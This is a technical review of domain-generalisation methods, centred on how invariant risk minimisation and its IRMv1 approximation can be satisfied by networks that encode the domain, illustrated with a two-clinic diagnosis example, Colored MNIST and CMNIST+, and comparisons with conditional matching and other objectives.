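Sometimes the domain affects the label directly. If hospitals use different criteria for diagnosing pneumonia, the same lungs can get different labels, and no representation can make the label independent of the hospital. Invariant risk minimisation looks for one classifier that is optimal in every domain, and in this case none exists. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) proposes estimating the domain's effect instead of removing it.

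They assume that new domains come from the same population as the training domains, and that a domain's whole effect is to shift the model's score up or down by a fixed amount. For a yes-or-no label, the model can be written as

P(Y = 1 | X, domain e) = σ(β · F(X) + b_e)

where σ turns a score into a probability and b_e is the domain's offset. The offsets follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and training estimates its spread. Because the offset of a new domain is unknown, the model averages over the possible offsets. For a yes-or-no decision, this amounts to ignoring the offset and predicting "yes" whenever β · F(X) is at least zero.

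This could work perfectly at the two clinics, with offsets of +2.2 for clinic A and −2.2 for clinic B, the log-odds of illness at each. The shared part of the model would then rely only on the clue, and the model would be right 75% of the time at a new clinic.

But the model also assumes that the inputs are independent of the offset, and in this example the images reveal the clinic. The network could therefore recognise the clinic and add 2.2 or −2.2 to the score itself, leaving nothing for the offsets to explain. The training objective doesn't prevent this. It maximises the likelihood averaged over possible offsets, which can't exceed the likelihood at the single best offset, and the network can match that through the shortcut. The method therefore depends on the shared structure being easier to learn. Two clinics are also far too few to estimate how much offsets vary across a whole population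 of clinics.

In simulations where the domain did add a fixed amount to the outcome, the method's predictions were close to the best possible. When the domain also changed how another variable affected the outcome, the method did worse but still beat plain training and the invariance methods. It also had the highest accuracy on Camelyon17's lymph-node images from hospitals not in the training data.

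The results on molecules are harder to interpret. The task was to predict whether a molecule would be active in a laboratory test, and each domain was a group of molecules with the same core structure. In four such tests, the new method's accuracy was 90.8%, 82.8%, 86.6% and 77.1%, compared with 81.0%, 79.0%, 64.9% and 65.4% for plain training. The 82.8% and 86.6% accuracies were identical across runs to three decimal places, as they would be if the model called every molecule inactive. If it did, always predicting the share of active molecules would have given mean squared errors of 0.142 and 0.116, slightly better than the model's 0.149 and 0.120. The invariance methods may have failed on these tests even though the new method learned little chemistry.

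### Routing by estimated domain

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, use the domain more directly. They assume that an image has two parts: content, which depends only on the class, and what they call bias, such as the background, which also depends on the domain. The bias is useful if it says something about the class that the content doesn't. Their method, BAG, trains a network to separate the two parts. One classifier estimates the domain from the bias, and a separate predictor for each training domain, called an expert, estimates the class. BAG weights the experts by how likely each domain is:

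P(Y | bias) = Σₑ P(e | bias) P(Y | bias, e)

It then adds the evidence from the content.

At the two clinics, this combination makes the same decisions as the domain shortcut, so at a new clinic with clinic A's scanner it would label everyone ill. BAG's protection comes from a second step, which needs unlabelled images from the new domain. The content predictor guesses the classes of these images, and BAG retrains the bias predictor on the guesses. It then corrects for the content predictor's known error rates:

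P(Y = 1 | bias) = (q + h₀ − 1) / (h₀ + h₁ − 1)

Here q is the share of positive guesses among images with that bias, and h₀ and h₁ are the content predictor's accuracies on the two classes.

For the clue, h₀ and h₁ are both 0.75. If half the patients at the third clinic are ill, the clue points to illness in half of all patients there, and the formula gives (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.5. The clinic then contributes no evidence, and the model relies on the clue. If 80% are ill, the clue points to illness in 65% of all patients there, and the formula gives 0.8, the correct rate. BAG therefore estimates the new clinic's effect without labels. The correction works only if the clue is as reliable at the new clinic as at the old ones, and it becomes unstable when the clue is weak, because the denominator approaches zero.

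On PACS, BAG averaged 83.4%, compared with 81.5% for the next best method and 78.0% for plain training. Its lead over the next best method was only 0.3 points on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects, and 0.2 points on the larger DomainNet. Part of BAG's advantage over plain training may come from adapting to test images, which plain training doesn't do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that developers can rarely verify the conditions needed to separate content from bias.

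### Invariances that only some domains share

A feature can be stable across some domains but not all. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that forcing one representation to match across every domain discards such features. They study an objective that rewards information about the class and penalises every pair of domains whose features differ within a class. Adding a domain adds new pairs, and no penalty can be negative, so the best achievable score can't rise. If the features match perfectly within each class, their information about the class can't rise either.

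The proof accounts for the harm from the extra constraints but not the benefit of extra domains, which can expose features that only seemed reliable. Both effects appeared in an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues with coloured, rotated digits. As they added domains while keeping the total amount of training data fixed, accuracy first rose and later fell. For CORAL, a method that matches the means and covariances of features across all domains, accuracy ended 2.6 points below its peak with weak matching and 7.9 points below with the strongest.

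The paper's own method, MESSI, uses a router to divide each image among six small networks, again called experts, and takes a weighted sum of their outputs as the final representation. If the router sends an expert many images of the same class from two domains, training pulls the expert's features for that class together across those domains. It does little to align features across other pairs of domains. On the digits, accuracy ended only 1.9 points below its peak. Across four standard benchmarks, MESSI averaged 66.2%, compared with 61.9% for plain training of the same pretrained network.

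Experiments on PACS separate the causes of the improvement:

| Training | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| Plain training, no experts | 86.2% |
| Experts, no matching | 89.1% |
| Experts, matching all domains | 87.1% |
| Experts, matching random subsets | 87.0% |
| Experts, matching chosen by the router | 89.0% |
| The same, with extra terms for confident and balanced routing | 90.9% |

Matching all domains lowered accuracy by 2 points, which supports the case against global invariance. But matching only the domains chosen by the router improved on no matching only after Nguyen and colleagues added the routing terms. Well over half of the total gain came from using experts. AFLAC's 68.0% on PACS is 18 points below what plain training of a newer pretrained network achieves in the table.

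MESSI needs no data from the new domain, but its router must send new images to experts that suit them. If a new domain shares no stable features with any group of training domains, no expert will suit its images. Training MESSI also took about twelve times as long as plain training of a standard image network.

### Keeping unstable features alongside stable ones

In medical segmentation, a network marks the organ or tumour in a scan point by point. A tissue's brightness helps with this, but it depends on the scanner and can change completely between CT and MRI. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) give their network both the raw brightness and more stable features from a frozen network trained on synthetic scans. They assume that the stable features relate to the anatomy in the same way in every domain, and that brightness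 adds useful information within each domain.

Ordinary training on both inputs can lead the network to rely on brightness and make little use of the stable features. MaskGen addresses this by randomly hiding some of the input channels at each training step. Because brightness is sometimes missing, the network has to learn to use the stable features as well. Under some technical conditions, Diaz and colleagues prove that training can't converge to a solution that doesn't use them. The method needs no domain labels.

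They also prove that, in every domain, the best predictor using both inputs beats the best predictor using stable features alone. But the best predictor for a new domain depends on how brightness relates to anatomy there, which the network did not see in training. The theorem shows that brightness contains useful information in the new domain, but only experiments can show whether a network trained elsewhere will use it correctly.

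MaskGen had the best average rank among ten methods on six datasets. When trained on CT scans of the brain's blood vessels and tested on MRI, it scored 47.8 out of 100 for overlap with the correct outlines, compared with 24.6 for plain training and 37.6 for the next best method. On abdominal MRI from a different phase of the scan, it scored 46.0, while a method based on strong augmentation scored 50.3.

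These comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from keeping brightness, because plain training had no access to the stable features. The validation scores are more informative:

| Data | Stable features only | With brightness, nothing hidden | With brightness, best rate of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain blood vessels, CT to MRI | 51.7 | 49.0 | 52.2 |
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 64.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 |
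| Abdominal MRI, different phase | 54.7 | 51.8 | 60.6 |
| Brain tumours, different MRI sequence | 41.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 |
| Prostate, different hospitals | 83.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Heart, more severe disease | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.5 |

Adding brightness without hiding anything lowered the score on three of the six datasets. Adding it with hiding raised the score on all six, by 0.5 to 5.9 points. For the blood vessels, where MaskGen's advantage over plain training was largest, nearly all the benefit came from the stable features.

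## How can a network satisfy invariant risk minimisation by encoding the domain?

Marginal matching penalises a network for revealing the domain, and so discards evidence about the class. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) avoids this by requiring only that the features have the same relation to the class in every training domain. Some feature values can still be more common in one domain than in another. But this relation can only be compared across domains for feature values that occur in more than one of them. If a representation identifies the domain exactly, no feature value occurs in two domains, so the representation meets IRM's requirement even if the model would do badly at a new hospital.

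### What IRM requires

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical set of cow photographs from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the other 90% do. The link between cows and grass therefore varies by country, while the link between cows and their shape presumably doesn't. IRM uses such differences to select which features to keep.

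Let R_e be the average loss in domain e. IRM chooses the feature function F and the classifier G to minimise

Σₑ R_e(G∘F), subject to: G is the best possible classifier on F(X) in every training domain e

The constraint means that nobody could improve on G in domain e by keeping F and retraining the classifier on that domain alone.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts Y from two inputs, X₁ and X₂. Y is X₁ plus noise, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ and the noise in Y each have variance 10 in the first domain and 20 in the second. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1 in both domains, but for X₂ alone it is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. A single classifier can therefore be optimal in both domains if F keeps only X₁, but not if it keeps X₂. Ordinary training would use both inputs, because X₂ contains extra information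 about Y.

For a yes-or-no class and the usual cross-entropy loss, the best classifier outputs the true probability of the class given the features. The constraint then becomes

E[Y | F(X) = h, domain e] = E[Y | F(X) = h, domain e′]

for every pair of training domains and every value h that occurs in both. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, one of IRM's inventors, writes the same condition as a statement of independence: once F(X) is known, the domain says nothing more about the class.

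Checking the constraint exactly would mean retraining a classifier for every domain each time F changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation called IRMv1. The network outputs a single score F(X), which for a yes-or-no class is the log-odds of "yes", and the classifier does nothing but multiply this score by w = 1. Training minimises

Σₑ [ R_e(F) + λ (dR_e(wF)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative measures whether scaling all of a domain's scores up or down by the same factor would lower the loss in that domain. With cross-entropy, it equals the domain's average of (σ(F) − Y)F, where σ turns a score into a probability. It is zero when the scores are neither too confident nor too cautious overall for that domain.

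This is a much weaker test than the original constraint, because it checks one number per domain instead of a probability for every value of the features. Arjovsky and colleagues warned that a model could pass it without being invariant. They expected the ordinary loss to rule out such models, but left open whether it always would.

### Why a readable domain makes the constraint empty

Arjovsky and colleagues state the condition only for values that occur in both domains, and Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, restate it as a theorem. This restriction has a surprising consequence when the input reveals the domain exactly. Suppose every X-ray carries a mark that identifies its hospital, and the network keeps the whole image, so that F(X) = X.

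1. No image could have come from two hospitals, so there is no value h at which to compare them.
2. Ordinary training on unlimited data gives the classifier that outputs P(Y | X). Since the image identifies the hospital, this is the same as P(Y | X, E).
3. No classifier can have a lower expected loss at any hospital than one that outputs the true probabilities for that hospital. The classifier from ordinary training is therefore optimal at every hospital and meets IRM's constraint.
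4. IRM minimises the same total loss as ordinary training, but over fewer models. The best model overall is among those that remain, so it is also IRM's solution.

Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2020) prove a more general version in *Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains*. The network's representation has to keep everything in the input that helps to predict the label, but it can discard the rest. They describe IRM's constraint as vacuous for any representation that meets this condition.

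The statement of independence gives the same result, since learning the domain adds nothing to features that already identify it.

The condition holds exactly for the molecules that Jin and colleagues studied. Chemists group molecules by their *scaffold*, the core that remains after removing the side chains, and a computer can work out the scaffold from the molecule itself. One toxicity dataset had 1,600 scaffolds, and 75% of them had only one molecule. With domains that small, any difference between two molecules may look like a difference between domains. Hospitals are a less extreme case, but the networks that Compton and colleagues trained on chest X-rays stored enough information to identify the hospital almost perfectly.

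Arjovsky and colleagues knew that inputs from different domains might not overlap. In the dialogue that closes their paper, two students suggest that a simple classifier, such as a linear one, might still extend a pattern from one region of the inputs to another. But a simple classifier gives little protection if F is a deep network, because F can identify the domain and turn it into a score before the classifier is applied.

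### Scoring the two clinics

At the two clinics described earlier, where 90% of the patients at A and 10% at B are ill, a network that encodes only the clinic should output each clinic's log-odds of illness, 2.20 at A and −2.20 at B. The average loss at each clinic is then

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats

where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. The scores match each clinic's rate of illness exactly, so no rescaling can improve them and the IRMv1 penalty is zero.

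A network that encodes only the real clue, which is right 75% of the time, should output ln 3, about 1.10, when the clue points to illness and −1.10 when it points to health. Its loss is −0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 = 0.562 nats at both clinics. The clue is right equally often at both, so the IRMv1 penalty is again zero. Since neither model is penalised, the one that encodes the clinic scores better because its loss is lower, however large λ is.

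The clue does even worse under the original constraint. A patient whose clue points to illness has a 96% chance of being ill at clinic A but only a 25% chance at clinic B. Because this probability differs between the clinics, the clue violates the constraint, whereas clinic identity satisfies it.

How much each clinic would gain from its own classifier is a more gradual measure of the failure. Jin and colleagues write IRM's constraint as a penalty on this gap, and Tang and Liu list a published method that uses such a penalty. The table gives the average loss and both penalties for four representations, including a slightly unreliable signal of the clinic.

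| What the representation contains | Loss (nats) | IRMv1 penalty | Gap to each clinic's own best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |
| A signal of the clinic, right 99% of the time | 0.342 | 0 | 0.017 |
| The real clue | 0.562 | 0 | 0.286 |
| The clinic and the clue | 0.277 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the solution that ordinary training would reach with unlimited data. It meets every version of the constraint and has the lowest loss, but it makes the same diagnoses as a model that uses only the clinic.

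The second row shows that the problem remains even when the network sometimes misidentifies the clinic. Strictly, the 99% signal breaks the original constraint, because a patient who looks like one from clinic A has a 90% chance of illness at clinic A but a 10% chance at clinic B. But such mistakes are rare, so the gap is small, and the penalty on the real clue is about 17 times larger. In this example, IRMv1 doesn't penalise the mistakes at all, and any signal of the clinic that is right more than about 81% of the time has a lower loss than the real clue.

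The clue fails because it identifies the clinic with only 70% accuracy, while any representation that meets the original constraint must identify it with at least 90% accuracy. Under that constraint, the same features imply the same probability of illness at both clinics. The predicted probabilities must then average 90% at clinic A and 10% at clinic B, because those are the true rates. If we guess the clinic from each prediction, choosing A with the predicted probability of illness, we choose A for 90% of patients at clinic A and 10% of patients at clinic B, so the guess is right 90% of the time at both clinics.

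If an image showed the disease perfectly, a model could reach 90% harmlessly, because the true diagnosis identifies the clinic that well. Guo and colleagues likewise treat a representation equal to the class as IRM's intended solution. When the signs of disease are less reliable and disease rates differ this much, a model needs extra information about the clinic to meet IRM's constraint, and the shortcut depends mainly on that same information.

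### How other objectives rank the clinic and the clue

IRM is one of several objectives that use domain labels in the hope of better generalisation. V-REx, a form of *risk extrapolation*, adds λ times the variance of the losses across domains. *Worst-domain training* minimises the loss in whichever domain has the highest loss. *Worst-group training* does the same for groups formed by crossing domain with class. With losses averaged over the two clinics, the scores are:

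| Objective | Encoding the clinic | Encoding the real clue | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: average loss | 0.325 | 0.562 | Clinic |
| IRMv1: average loss plus gradient penalty | 0.325 + 0 | 0.562 + 0 | Clinic |
| V-REx: average loss plus variance penalty | 0.325 + 0 | 0.562 + 0 | Clinic |
| Worst-domain training | 0.325 | 0.562 | Clinic |
| Worst-group training, by domain and class | 2.303 | 0.562 | Clue |

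According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the variance penalty discourages models that do well in one domain only by failing in another. A model that encodes the clinic does equally well at both clinics, so it has no penalty. Its losses are equal because the example is symmetric. If 30% of the patients at clinic B were ill, encoding the clinic would give losses of 0.325 and 0.611, and with a large enough λ, using the clue would score better. Raising λ does not have this effect under IRMv1, because a model that outputs each clinic's true rate has zero penalty whatever the rates are.

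Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a solution of worst-domain training is also a stationary point (where the slope is zero, as at a minimum) of some weighted average of the domains' losses. No weighting could help at the two clinics, because encoding the clinic gives the lower loss at each.

Only the last objective counts healthy patients at clinic A separately from the ill majority there. A model that encodes only the clinic gives these patients a 10% chance of being healthy, for a loss of −ln 0.1 = 2.303. Using the clue as well as the clinic lowers this loss only to 1.873. A model that uses only the clue has a loss of 0.562 in all four groups, and no model can have a lower maximum loss across the groups. If the four groups counted equally, the clinic would not help predict the disease, so the lowest possible average loss would be 0.562, and the highest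 of four losses can't be below their average.

### Why the original coloured digits hid the problem

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other, but a random 25% of the labels are flipped, so the digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain.

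| Model | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRMv1 performed nearly as well as the network that never saw the colours. This result somewhat overstates how well the method works because, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, the search for its settings used accuracy in the test domain.

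More importantly, the dataset contains a colour shortcut but no domain shortcut. Both classes are equally common in both training domains, so knowing the domain alone does not help predict the class. The domain is also nearly impossible to recognise. Colour agrees with the digit's shape in 65% of the images in one domain and 70% in the other, so even the best possible classifier would identify an image's domain only 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With so much overlap, IRM's comparison works as intended. The probability of the class given the colour differs between domains, while the probability given the shape is 75% in both.

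### CMNIST+

Guo and colleagues designed a harder version, CMNIST+, in which colour, class and domain are all related. It has three colours and a parameter ρ that sets the strength of the correlations. Shape is again right 75% of the time overall. With ρ = 0.8, the colours are:

| Domain | Share of class 1 | Colours of class 1 | Colours of class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | 90% | 80% green, 10% blue, 10% red | 10% green, 10% blue, 80% red |
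| Training domain 2 | 10% | 10% green, 80% blue, 10% red | 10% green, 10% blue, 80% red |
| Test domain | 50% | 10% green, 10% blue, 80% red | 40% green, 40% blue, 20% red |

Most images in domain 1 are green and most in domain 2 are red. A model could guess the domain from the colour and then predict the class common in that domain.

The accuracy of this domain rule follows from the table. In domain 1, 73% of the images are green (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 10% in domain 2. The best guess is therefore domain 1 for a green image and domain 2 for any other colour, so the rule predicts class 1 for green images and class 0 for the rest.

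- In domain 1, it is right about green images of class 1 (72% of the domain) and other images of class 0 (9%), for a total of 81%.
- In domain 2, the same two groups make up 1% and 81%, for a total of 82%.
- In the test domain, they make up 5% and 30%, for a total of 35%.

The domain rule is therefore 81.5% accurate across the two training domains and 35% accurate in the test domain, the same figures that Guo and colleagues derive. Shape is only 75% accurate in training, so a model that minimises training error should choose the domain rule. A third rule, which predicts class 0 for red and class 1 for the other colours, is 85% accurate in training but only 20% accurate in the test domain. Guo and colleagues expected ordinary training to learn this colour rule and IRM to learn the domain rule.

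They trained a small image network, letting ordinary training run for a few hundred steps before switching on the IRMv1 penalty. The test accuracies, averaged over ten runs, were:

| ρ | Domain rule in training (theory) | Domain rule in test (theory) | Ordinary training | IRMv1 | Ordinary training on grey images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 81.5% | 35% | 30.2% | 58.0% | 73.1% |
| 0.85 | 84.9% | 35% | 27.8% | 50.6% | 73.5% |
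| 0.9 | 88.3% | 35% | 24.6% | 49.3% | 73.6% |

IRMv1 was much less accurate than the grey-image network, and at the two higher settings it did no better than guessing. It was still 23 to 28 points more accurate than ordinary training, and well above the 35% expected from the domain rule. Guo and colleagues suggest that the networks also learned something about shape.

They then built datasets between the original and CMNIST+ by blending the two sets of colour probabilities and changing the class rates in steps. IRMv1's accuracy fell gradually as the training data became more like CMNIST+. They chose all their models using only the training domains, so the decline can't be due to the different way the original experiment chose its settings.

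### Did the networks escape through the gap?

Guo and colleagues explain the result by the gap in IRM's constraint. They argue that a network that encodes the domain produces representations that don't overlap between domains, so IRM has nothing to compare. That argument is sound when the input reveals the domain exactly, but CMNIST+ images don't. At ρ = 0.8, the best possible guess of the domain from colour is right 81.5% of the time, and adding shape doesn't improve it. All three colours occur in both domains, so any representation based on colour overlaps completely.

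The constraint therefore applies, and the domain rule does not satisfy it even approximately, although Guo and colleagues say it does. In their appendix, the probability of class 1 for a green image is 0.986 in domain 1 and 0.1 in domain 2. For images of the other two colours together, it is 0.67 in domain 1 and 0.10 in domain 2.

Shape breaks the constraint too, although Guo and colleagues present it as the invariant feature, with the same P(Y | shape) in every domain. If neither kind of shape made class 1 more than 75% likely, class 1 could not make up 90% of domain 1. According to the appendix, Guo and colleagues flipped the labels first and then assigned the images to domains by their flipped labels. This makes P(Y | shape) differ between domains. A digit from 0 to 4 belongs to class 1 with a probability of 96% in domain 1 and 25% in domain 2, as with the clue at the two clinics. The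 reverse relation, P(shape | Y), stays constant, and conditional matching compares this relation.

No representation of these images can meet IRM's original constraint, so the networks can't have satisfied it by encoding the domain. By the argument used for the clinics, when the class rates are 90% and 10%, a representation must identify the domain at least 90% of the time to meet the constraint. The best possible accuracy at identifying the domain from these images is 81.5% at ρ = 0.8 and 88.3% at ρ = 0.9.

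The weakness of IRMv1's test offers a better explanation. At ρ = 0.8, a model that outputs a score of about 1.67 for green images and −1.40 for all others makes the same decisions as the domain rule. In domain 1, its scores are not confident enough for green images and much too confident for the others, and the two errors cancel in the derivative. They also cancel in domain 2, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero in both domains. The model's average loss is 0.473 nats, compared with 0.562 for shape alone, which also has zero penalty. IRMv1 therefore scores this version of the domain rule as better than shape, even though the two domains' representations overlap.

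This calculation shows what the objective allows, but the trained networks' 58% accuracy suggests that they learned some mixture of shape and colour. Guo and colleagues' model selection may also have contributed, because in each run they kept the model with the lowest validation loss in the training domains, where relying on colour lowers the ordinary loss. One could test the gap itself by adding to each digit a mark that identifies its domain, so that the representations of the two domains need not overlap at all.

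### Why balancing the classes didn't help

Balancing the classes within each domain should remove the incentive to encode the domain. Guo and colleagues tried this by oversampling the rarer class, but IRMv1's test accuracy didn't improve.

Balancing also made another colour rule look invariant. At ρ = 0.8, red images make up 10% of class 1 and 80% of class 0 in both training domains. After balancing, the probability of class 1 is therefore 11% for a red image and 82% for any other image in both domains. A representation that records only whether an image is red fully meets IRM's original constraint, without any gap in the overlap. Predictions based on it are right 85% of the time in training, compared with 75% for shape.

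Shape also meets the constraint once the classes are balanced, so a model can use both features. But the colour evidence is stronger and determines every decision. In the test domain the association with red reverses, and the model is right only 20% of the time.

This is a different failure from encoding the domain. Nothing in the training data shows that the link between red and class 0 can change, so a method that relies on differences between the training domains cannot detect the problem. Another training domain could reveal it if red had a different relation to the class there.

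### Two failures that need no domain shortcut

IRM can also fail when the class rate is the same in every domain, so that encoding the domain alone would not help a model predict the class. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study such a case in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. Each input mixes stable features with environmental features whose relation to the class changes between domains.

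When the input is a linear mixture of the features and F is linear, IRM succeeds under mild conditions if there are more training domains than environmental features. Otherwise, the environmental features can combine into one that looks stable across the training domains. Suppose there are two training domains and two environmental features, each with noise of variance 1. In the first domain, the features average 2 and 1 for one class, and −2 and −1 for the other. In the second, they average 1 and 2, or −1 and −2. Each feature is more informative in one domain than in the other, but their sum averages 3 or −3 in both. The sum meets IRM's constraint, and using it lowers the training loss. In a new domain where the signs are reversed, the sum predicts the wrong class.

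Images can have very many environmental features, so collecting enough domains is rarely realistic. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a model using only environmental features can meet the constraint. If those features are informative enough, the same model can make fewer errors in the training domains than the best model based on stable features.

Their result for non-linear networks is more pessimistic. They construct a model that uses only stable features for inputs close to those seen in training, and all features everywhere else. With many environmental features, it behaves like the ideal model on nearly all the training data, and its penalty is almost zero. In a domain far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model. If the relation between the environmental features and the class is also reversed strongly enough there, its error rate is close to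 97.5% or higher. The model detects whether an input resembles the training data, somewhat as a domain shortcut does, but it uses the right features for inputs that do. The construction shows that such a model exists and scores well, but it doesn't show that training would find it.

Kamath and colleagues identify a different problem, which arises when IRM is replaced with IRMv1. They reduce Colored MNIST to two binary inputs, shape and colour, with equally common classes. In their main example, shape predicts the wrong label 10% of the time in every domain, while colour does so 20% of the time in one training domain and 25% in the other. IRM's original constraint allows a model only to use shape alone or ignore the input. The scalar test behind IRMv1 allows two more solutions that use colour, and one of them has the lowest training loss.

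They compared the solutions in a domain where colour is wrong 90% of the time, using half the squared error as the loss:

| Solution | Loss in the new domain |
|---|---|
| IRM's original constraint | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.28 |
| Scalar test, enforced exactly | 0.38 |
| Ignoring the input | 0.50 |

Enforcing the weaker test exactly was worse than not enforcing it. Shape is more reliable than colour in this example, so the first three solutions make the same yes-or-no decisions and differ only in their confidence. Adding more training domains doesn't help as long as colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these error rates, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training, but it did worse in a network that processed shape and colour separately, which is closer to the theory.

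The failures differ in whether the original constraint would prevent them and whether more training domains would help.

| Failure | Does it pass IRM's original constraint? | Do more training domains help? |
|---|---|---|
| The representation identifies the domain exactly | Yes | Not if each new domain is equally recognisable |
| A combination of environmental features looks stable | Yes | Yes, once they outnumber those features |
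| The model is invariant only near the training data | Almost | Only if they cover the range of possible domains |
| Errors cancel in the scalar test | No | Not in Kamath and colleagues' example |

A better approximation to IRM would address only the last of these. The first requires a different objective. Jin and colleagues propose judging a representation by how well a classifier trained on the other domains works on the one left out. If the representation encoded only which clinic a patient came from, a classifier trained at clinic B would not have learned how to score patients at clinic A, and this objective would penalise the gap that IRM overlooks.

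Looking back in 2026, Lopez-Paz writes that the evidence for IRM's superiority over ordinary training "was limited". He blames the difficulty of the optimisation and class labels that carry little information about how a model reached its answer. Researchers still build on IRM. *ProME* (2026), for example, includes both IRM's gradient penalty and the variance penalty of risk extrapolation in a method meant to protect the worst-off groups.

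## Which training objectives keep the domain shortcut out?

Marginal matching penalises useful evidence of disease, and IRM lets a network retain information about the clinic. Conditional matching avoids both problems at the two clinics because it compares only patients with the same diagnosis. It can still allow other shortcuts, and it has no effect on classes that come from a single domain.

### Comparing domains within each class

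Conditional matching requires

P(F(X) | Y, E) = P(F(X) | Y)

Conditional matching requires the features within each class to have the same distribution in every domain. If the representation encodes only the clinic, all ill patients at clinic A have one feature value and all ill patients at clinic B have another, so the distributions don't overlap. If it encodes the diagnosis instead, every ill patient has the same value at both clinics, and the distributions match. Guo and colleagues proposed adding conditional matching to IRM for this reason.

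The imperfect clue, which marginal matching penalises, also passes, since it points to illness in 75% of ill patients at either clinic.

An empty representation passes too, so training has to weigh the mismatch against the ordinary loss. A natural measure of the mismatch is I(E;F|Y), the information that the features give about the domain once the class is known. For the two clinics, in nats:

| What the representation contains | Loss | Mismatch | Total, weight 1 | Total, weight 2 |
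|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.650 | 0.975 |
| The clinic and the clue | 0.277 | 0.325 | 0.602 | 0.927 |
| The clue and a signal of the clinic, right 90% of the time | 0.393 | 0.146 | 0.539 | 0.685 |
| The real clue | 0.562 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.562 |

With a weight of 1, the third row has the lowest total, and that model still follows the clinic signal whenever the signal and the clue conflict. With a weight of 2, the model that uses only the clue has the lowest total. Under IRMv1, no weight was large enough to change the ranking.

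### Two ways to measure the mismatch

Guo and colleagues tried two versions. The first uses a kernel distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A kernel k(z, z′) is a similarity score that is high when two representations are close. For one class and two domains, the distance is

average k within the first domain + average k within the second − 2 × average k between them

With a suitable kernel, this is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The full loss adds up the distances over all classes and pairs of domains:

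Σₑ [R_e + α × IRMv1 penalty in e] + β Σ_y Σ_{e≠e′} MMD(class y in e, class y in e′)

The second version uses a discriminator, as domain-adversarial training does, but this discriminator receives the true class along with the representation. Training looks for

min over F, max over D, of Σₑ [R_e + α × IRMv1 penalty in e] + β × average of log D(E | F(X), Y)

The discriminator and the network train alternately, as in domain-adversarial training. The discriminator takes ten steps to learn to predict each example's domain from its representation and class. The network then takes one step to lower the class loss and the IRM penalty and raise the discriminator's loss.

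The discriminator already has the class, so a feature that reveals only the class doesn't help it. With an ideal discriminator, the last term equals β times the mismatch in the table, apart from a constant. Any signal of the clinic is therefore penalized, whereas under AFLAC a blurred signal scored slightly better than no signal.

### The repair experiment

Guo and colleagues tested both versions on CMNIST+, their coloured digits in which colour, class and domain are all related. The accuracies in the test domain were:

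| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| MMD within each class | 23.0% | 25.2% | 24.2% |
| Discriminator that sees the class | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| IRMv1 | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| IRMv1 with MMD | 67.1% | 58.5% | 49.0% |
| IRMv1 with the discriminator | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

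Adding the discriminator to IRMv1 closed most of the gap to the network given no colour information at ρ = 0.8, but made no difference at ρ = 0.9. Without IRMv1, at every setting, the discriminator beat ordinary training by less than 2 points and MMD did worse than ordinary training.

Matching alone can fail because it does not exclude the colour rule, which records only whether an image is red and also looks invariant after balancing. Within each class, the share of red images is the same in both training domains, so this rule satisfies conditional matching exactly. However, the association between red and the class reverses in the test domain.

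The combination's success is harder to explain. IRM's original constraint would reject the red feature, because the probability that a red image belongs to class 1 is 53% in one training domain and 1% in the other. But the feature passes IRMv1's gradient test, because a model that outputs a score of about −2.59 for red images and 0.99 for all others has a zero gradient in both domains. This model's average loss is 0.435 nats, compared with 0.562 for shape alone. Neither penalty counts against it, so the combined objective rates it above the intended model. The 70.2% must therefore depend partly on how training proceeded, for example on which features the networks learned before the IRM penalty switched on. That makes the result less certain to carry over to other data.

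### Learning the shortcut in order to exclude it

Conditional matching is meant to suppress the domain signal. Several other methods deliberately learn the unreliable features first, then use them to keep the final model from relying on the domain shortcut.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) applies IRM without recorded domains. Its method, EIIL, first trains an ordinary reference model. It then divides the training examples into two artificial domains, choosing the split that maximises the reference model's IRM penalty, and trains a new model with IRM on those domains. If the reference model relies on colour, one good split puts the images whose colour agrees with the class in one domain and the rest in the other, which makes it as clear as possible that colour is unreliable.

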